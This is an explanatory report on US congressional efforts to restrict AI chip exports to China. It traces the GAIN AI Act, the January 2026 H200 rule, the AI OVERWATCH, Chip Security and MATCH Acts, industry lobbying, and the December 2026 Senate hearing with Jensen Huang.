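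Banks called the measure "simply an American first amendment" on Steve Bannon's podcast, according to *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (Washington Technology). Warren put more weight on small firms, which she said shouldn't have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants". Banks was also open about wanting to beat China. *Jim Banks' AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025) quotes him promising that the bill "will not restrict chip exports to our allies".

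Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, made the economic argument. Its president, Brad Carson, said that "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. cannot use", in a statement quoted in *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* (Tom's Hardware). ARI also wrote to the Senate with American Compass, a conservative think tank.

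Microsoft supported the bill, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that officials in Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff they supported it too. Both companies buy huge numbers of Nvidia chips, compete with Chinese cloud providers abroad, and could use the exemption for trusted companies. Anthropic's position is less clear. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, openly supports export controls, but Transformer reported that no major frontier AI company had issued a formal statement on the bill as of October 2025. Chris MacKenzie of ARI told Transformer that AI companies were afraid to speak because Nvidia "can move you to the back of the line". That is an opponent's guess, though a company that depends on one supplier might well worry about it.

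### The supply dispute

Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve anyone else, so the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist". That claim is not much of an argument against the bill. If it's wrong, the sponsors have found a real problem, and if it's right, Nvidia should usually be able to sign the certification, with some paperwork and a few weeks' wait.

The paperwork could matter, though, because Nvidia would have to forecast a year of supply in a volatile market and would face penalties for misrepresentation. Brookings points out that after an unexpected shortage, officials could decide that Nvidia should have foreseen it. They could also disagree with Nvidia about what a "standard" lead time is. Brookings also argues that Chinese buyers would offer less for chips they might lose at the last minute. This seems a smaller problem when chips are scarce, because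 sellers then have little reason to cut prices.

Whether chips were scarce was disputed. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors in late summer 2025 that "everything is sold out", but Nvidia later walked the remark back, distinguishing between chip sales and cloud rentals. The tech policy analyst Paul Triolo made the same distinction. MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* reports that in late 2024 buyers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead, but Triolo suggested that months of waiting may be normal for such complicated products. If he is right, the bill might do very little, because an order that arrives within a normal lead time is not part of a backlog, however long the customer has waited.

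White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in July 2025 that there was "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years, as quoted in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a commentary by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell. By autumn the large cloud companies were talking more about electricity. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said it had been short of "the space or the power" rather than processors. Amazon's Andy Jassy said that the bottleneck might be power and could later move to chips. An American company that can't plug in more chips doesn't lose much when Nvidia sells some to China. But these are two of Nvidia's biggest customers, and their experience may be quite different from a startup's. (Brookings, which uses both remarks against the bill, discloses that Amazon and Microsoft are donors. Since Microsoft supported the bill, that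 is hardly evidence of bias in this case.)

Even in a shortage, an export doesn't always displace an American order. Gregory Allen of CSIS argues that it does, since Nvidia has had more willing buyers than chips since 2022, so anything sold to China would have come "at the expense of customers elsewhere". Nvidia replied that selling H20s had "no impact" on its supply of other products. Nvidia is right about H20s already in a warehouse, because nobody can turn them into Blackwells. Its case is much weaker for new production. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the chips share components and factories, so Nvidia could use the capacity to make better chips for Americans instead. How far that is true depends on which part is scarce. If only Blackwells use that part, making fewer H20s wouldn't help.

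Chinese orders probably had almost no effect on American buyers in late 2025. After meeting Huang that December, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said that Nvidia's people "currently do not sell chips in China". If so, sales to China weren't delaying chips for American startups. The sponsors' argument was stronger as a warning about what would happen if large sales resumed.

Howell also objects that the bill covers older, weaker chips that pose no threat to national security. That is debatable, because the H20 runs finished models quickly. More importantly, the sponsors' argument is about factory capacity, and a weak chip can take up as much of it as a strong one. Taking that argument seriously means accepting Howell's and Reason's description of the bill as protectionism, or at least as industrial policy. Banks seemed comfortable with that, and spoke of putting America first.

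### The lobbying and the outcome

Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association lobbied against the bill. MeriTalk reported that Nvidia compared it to the Biden administration's diffusion rule. The comparison fit the September amendment, which required licenses for most of the world, far better than it fit the later standalone bills.

White House adviser David Sacks wanted as much of the world as possible to run on American technology. He called delays "a gift for Huawei", which can fill orders while American companies complete paperwork. According to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), Sacks was lobbying senators against the measure by late September, and the administration worried that it would clash with its recent deals on chip sales to China.

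The Senate passed its defense bill anyway on October 9, by 77 votes to 20. LegiScan's *US SB2296* lists the GAIN AI Act among the bill's titles. The vote is weak evidence of support for chip controls, because senators were voting on the whole defense bill, and Washington Technology reports that the GAIN AI Act was part of a package of noncontroversial amendments. In the House, Moolenaar's amendment, which closely matched Banks and Warren's, never got a floor vote, so House leaders would have had to accept the Senate's provision in negotiations for it to become law.

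In November the White House urged Congress to oppose the GAIN AI Act. On December 3 Huang met Trump and then met privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, as Brown (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*. Huang told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", which is close to what the bill proposed, although Nvidia opposed it. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, skipped the meeting and said that Huang wasn't "an objective, credible source". Warren, who was not invited, wanted Huang to testify in public.

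The final defense bill left out the GAIN AI Act and became law on December 18, according to Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. Huang's visit may have made little difference, because the White House had opposed the measure since September and the House had never adopted it.

### The H200 decision and the January 2026 rule

At the Capitol, Huang had also said that Nvidia couldn't "degrade the chips that we sell to China", because Chinese buyers wouldn't accept them. Five days later, on December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which was not a cut-down chip. The United States would take a 25% share, according to Loveless's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. Trump said the policy would "support American jobs", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and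 Macau*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limit just above it. The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company seeking a license for an H200 in Shanghai can therefore get case-by-case review, but BIS still presumes denial if the chip is for the company's data center in Malaysia.

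Warren said that the rule took up her bill's core policy. That's about half right.

| | GAIN AI Act (Senate bill) | January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Public offer to American buyers | At least 15 business days | None |
| American orders | No backlog for this or a comparable chip, and none foreseeable for 12 months | No delay to any existing or new US order for any of the seller's advanced chips |
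| Factory capacity | No foreseeable cut in critical capacity for American buyers | No capacity diverted from similar or better chips for US users |
| Price | No better terms for foreign buyers | No condition |
| Volume | No cap | At most half the computing power shipped to US customers in the same product |
| Testing | None | An independent US laboratory checks every shipment, by sampling |
| Without the certification | BIS must refuse | BIS presumes denial |

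The rule adopts the bill's protection for American orders and extends it to any of the seller's advanced chips. But it protects only orders for use in the United States, whereas the bill would also protect an American company's order for a data center in another country, such as Norway. Both allow for normal lead times, so both raise the problem of deciding what's normal.

The rule doesn't include the right of first refusal. In the example of the 10,000 H200s, the startup in Texas would never hear about the sale. If it had already placed an order, Nvidia would have to certify that the export wouldn't delay it, but BIS would rely mainly on Nvidia's own data to check this. A public notice would let customers tell BIS themselves if they expected a delay.

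The volume cap is looser than it sounds because BIS counts everything the company has shipped to American customers since the product's launch. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could export up to 500,000 to China, even if it had made most of the American sales long ago. The cap limits China's share, but it doesn't depend on whether Americans are short of chips now.

The testing requirement also lets the government tax the chips. Most of them are made in Taiwan, and sending them to an American laboratory for testing brings them into the United States, where they can be taxed. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that tariffs rose at the same time on chips with the same performance thresholds.

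BIS made the rule without public comment, as the law allows, and can drop any of these conditions the same way, whereas undoing a statute would take another act of Congress. The bill would have added a condition to sales that BIS could already refuse, while the rule opened up sales that BIS had almost always refused.

It was not clear that China would buy the H200. Sacks had argued that the United States should keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, but by the time BIS posted the rule, he was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

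## The AI OVERWATCH Act and the 2027 defense bill

The GAIN AI Act would have let China buy the chips that Americans didn't want. Banks's next bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban American companies from selling their best chips to China and give Congress a say over sales of weaker ones. It is due to go into the 2027 defense bill with two other export-control bills, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers the machines that make chips.

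### Mast's House bill

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the House version. The committee approved it 42 to 2, with one member voting present, on January 21, 2026, less than a week after BIS opened the way for H200 sales, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Mast modeled the bill on the rules for arms sales, under which the government must notify Congress of large deals and Congress can object. Exporters would need a license for chips above one threshold of computing power, and sales to countries of concern would be illegal above a second, higher threshold.

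The higher threshold covered Blackwell chips, which Trump had not allowed, but not the H200, which he had decided to allow. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, had his own bill that would have banned H200s too, but he praised Mast's as a compromise. Members voted along party lines to reject an amendment declaring that H200 sales to China endangered national security. Leaving the H200 decision alone probably made the bill easier for Republicans to support, because Mast could present it as backing Trump's existing limits.

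That did not satisfy David Sacks, who endorsed a social media post saying that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA". Mast said his text drew partly on "technical assistance" from the administration, but agencies often give such help on bills they don't support. Darrell Issa, the California Republican who voted present, wanted Congress to review a sale when the company applied for a license rather than at the end of the process, so that the review wouldn't delay production.

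### Two groups of chips

In late June Mast offered a revised version as an amendment to the House defense bill. Negotiators have since changed some of its terms. The text the House published covers the same data-center chips as the Senate GAIN AI Act, using the same four tests, and labels a more powerful group of them "restricted". BIS would have to refuse every license to send a restricted chip to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to any other arms-embargoed country that the State Department named. It would also have to refuse licenses for companies with a parent in one of those countries, so a Chinese company could not avoid the ban by building in Malaysia.

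A chip is restricted if its total processing performance (TPP) is 21,000 or more, the limit BIS set in January. It is also restricted if its performance density is 21 or more, just above the H200's density of about 19. For chips that first went on the market after January 1, 2026, the TPP limit is 4,800, and it is lower still for dense chips.

| Chip | TPP | First marketed | Sale to China under the June amendment |
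|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Before 2026 | Possible, after notice to Congress |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | Before 2026 | Possible, after notice to Congress |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | Before 2026 | BIS must refuse |
| A new chip designed for China | 20,000 | After January 1, 2026 | BIS must refuse |

The last row matters because Nvidia could design another chip to fit under a limit, as it did with the H20. Under the amendment, a new chip only slightly faster than an H200 would be off limits, even though the H200 was not. The chips China could legally buy would stay roughly the same as at the end of 2025, while American buyers moved to newer ones.

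The amendment's ban on restricted chips has no end date, but BIS could start changing the thresholds 24 months after the Commerce Department sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for beating China in AI. BIS would need a majority vote of an interagency committee, and the change could not harm national security. The 24-month wait is presumably why Meeks said in January that the bill would stop Blackwell sales for at least two years.

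The negotiated version reportedly cuts this to 18 months. If the mechanism is otherwise the same, BIS would still have to raise the limit before Blackwell sales could become legal in 2028. By then, Blackwells will be more than three years old, and a president who wants to allow the sales could make the same argument that Trump made for the H200.

### The 30-day window

BIS would have to send a license application for H200 chips to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days before approving it. The period would double for applications sent between July 10 and September 7, which covers the August recess. The committees would see how many chips the company wanted to sell and to whom. BIS would also have to certify, among other things, that the buyer would not help a hostile military or intelligence service and that the sale would not reduce Americans' access to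 chips or to components such as high-bandwidth memory.

The supply certification is a remnant of the GAIN AI Act. The government, rather than Nvidia, would now forecast supply and defend the forecast to Congress, and American customers would get no right of first refusal. Banks also kept the exemption for "trusted" American companies that run their own data centers abroad.

Congress could stop a sale during the 30 days by enacting a joint resolution. This power is weak, because a president whose administration wants to approve a sale is unlikely to sign a resolution against it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 Congress passed three such resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him. The notice may matter more, since an administration would have to tell lawmakers the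 Chinese buyer's name and the quantity before each sale.

The June amendment also had a much tougher provision, which would have canceled existing licenses and made BIS refuse all new ones, even for H20s, until two weeks after the Victory Strategy reached Congress. It set no deadline for the strategy, so the Commerce Department could have kept the freeze short by writing the strategy quickly. Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) summarizes the Senate version, which keeps the strategy, but does not mention a freeze. Faisal's account of the December agreement does not mention one either, so negotiators may have dropped the freeze.

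The negotiators seem to have added a provision on remote access to chips abroad, which neither an export ban nor a location check would stop. The license rules in Mast's amendment dealt with remote access only in the security standards for trusted American companies. Faisal reports that the negotiated bill also targets Chinese AI companies' use of chips in overseas data centers, with language that Senator Dave McCormick backed. How strict this is will depend on the text, particularly on whether data-center operators must find out who is behind each customer.

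### The Senate package

A coalition that included FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group, asked Congress in June to put chip controls in the defense bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already reported its bill, S. 4784, on June 15, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The chip measures came a month later in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders assemble for the full Senate to adopt. Banks announced on July 14 that he had "secured" his bill's place in the defense bill. This was a little premature, because Democrats voted that same day against starting debate, over the Iran war and the bill's cost, according to Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news report on his website.

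Banks described the bill as codifying Trump's policy, and the announcement said that the H200 rule had already adopted the core of the GAIN AI Act. This was a good tactic because the White House, which had helped defeat Banks's last bill, would find it harder to oppose one that put its own ban on Blackwell sales into law. The bill would still take away Trump's freedom to lift that ban, which was Sacks's complaint.

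The MATCH Act, from Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, targets China's ability to make its own chips. Chinese factories depend on machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The bill would push those countries to match American limits on sales and servicing within 150 days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) quotes Mast saying that without these tools "China can't make their own chips". According to American Compass, it was the most divisive of the three bills in committee, passing by 36 votes to 8. Faisal reports that negotiators later replaced an outright ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

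The House defense bill, H.R. 8800, probably contained none of the three bills. The House Armed Services Committee approved it on June 4, as MeriTalk reported, more than three weeks before Mast and Huizenga filed their amendments. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in late August American Compass and two other conservative groups were still urging House leaders to accept the Senate's chip provisions in the final bill. In November, Reuters also reported that all three bills were in the Senate package. Huizenga's amendment on the Chip Security Act therefore seems not to have made it into the House bill, though it is unclear whether the Rules Committee blocked it or Huizenga dropped it after the Senate acted.

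By early October the House and Senate were already reconciling their versions of the defense bill, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), although the full Senate had not passed one. In a reversal of the GAIN AI Act's fate, the AI OVERWATCH Act could become law without a separate vote in either chamber.

Nvidia and AMD spent September lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). A former congressional aide told Reuters that Nvidia was the biggest opponent of both the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.

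### The November allegations

In early November 2026, news broke that Jensen Huang had been in a relationship with Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang confirmed the relationship but says he never had any indication of such ties and doesn't believe Megaspeed diverted chips, according to CBS News. He resigned as Nvidia's chief executive but soon returned, after Trump vouched for him.

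Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reports that federal investigators are looking into whether chips were illegally rerouted and that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian companies. A Justice Department official said on December 3 that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. That statement does not clear Megaspeed, but the allegations against the company are still unproven.

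This made the bills politically harder to oppose, though it has no bearing on whether they would work. On November 9 Banks and Warren called for the AI OVERWATCH Act to go into the defense bill, citing Huang's confirmation of the relationship. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the White House was the remaining hurdle and that siding with Nvidia against Congress would now be "costly" for it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026), citing Reuters. MacKenzie's group supports the bills, but Scott's change of position a few weeks later is consistent with MacKenzie's assessment.

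### The December 3 hearing

Scott gave the three bills their last needed approval shortly before opening a Senate Banking Committee hearing with Huang as the witness. "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut," he said in his opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Huang had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but he told Scott he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that he said the smuggling happens after Nvidia has sold its chips to computer makers. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them.

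The admission supports the case for the Chip Security Act, whose sponsors had argued for 18 months that there was a problem to solve. Huang also said that some customers and countries might not accept Nvidia's new tracking software. Opponents of a mandate can cite that as a warning about lost sales, but it also suggests that a voluntary program would miss some of the buyers who most need checking. When Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said that knowing the end users was "a real problem" because they weren't his customers.

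Huang's position on the bills was less clear. Banks told him that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment, according to Faisal. Huang also told Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, that American companies should be free to sell older generations of chips abroad if the government allowed it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable".

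A ban on Blackwell sales to China would cost Nvidia little at first, because it can't make those sales now and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. The review of older chips could cost it more. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under license, but it still made $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips. Some of those chips may be too weak for the bill to cover.

### The remaining opposition

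Trump had not publicly said whether he supported the three bills. The White House declined to comment on them in November, and after the hearing it said only that the most advanced chips must go to American innovators, "not Chinese shell companies". That is compatible with the Blackwell ban but does not show whether the administration would accept congressional review of other sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

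Other opponents wanted Congress to leave chips out of the defense bill altogether. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that this would protect American technology without harming the chip industry. The Information Technology Industry Council, to which Nvidia belongs, says the measures could weaken American competitiveness and complicate export policy. Chow reported that China's embassy objected in July to "inserting negative content about China" into the bill.

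The competitiveness argument is stronger against the MATCH Act and the review of older chips than against the Blackwell ban, which wouldn't change current sales. It is also fair to object that members can't vote on these controls separately and may have only days to read the final wording. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee debated and approved a version of each bill, which is more scrutiny than many additions to the defense bill get.

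As of December 5, 2026, Congress has enacted none of the three. BIS's January rule still governs H200 sales, and the bar on Blackwells is still a policy that the administration could change without Congress. If both chambers pass the compromise, Trump could stop the chip measures only by vetoing the entire defense bill. He has vetoed a defense bill once before, in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021.
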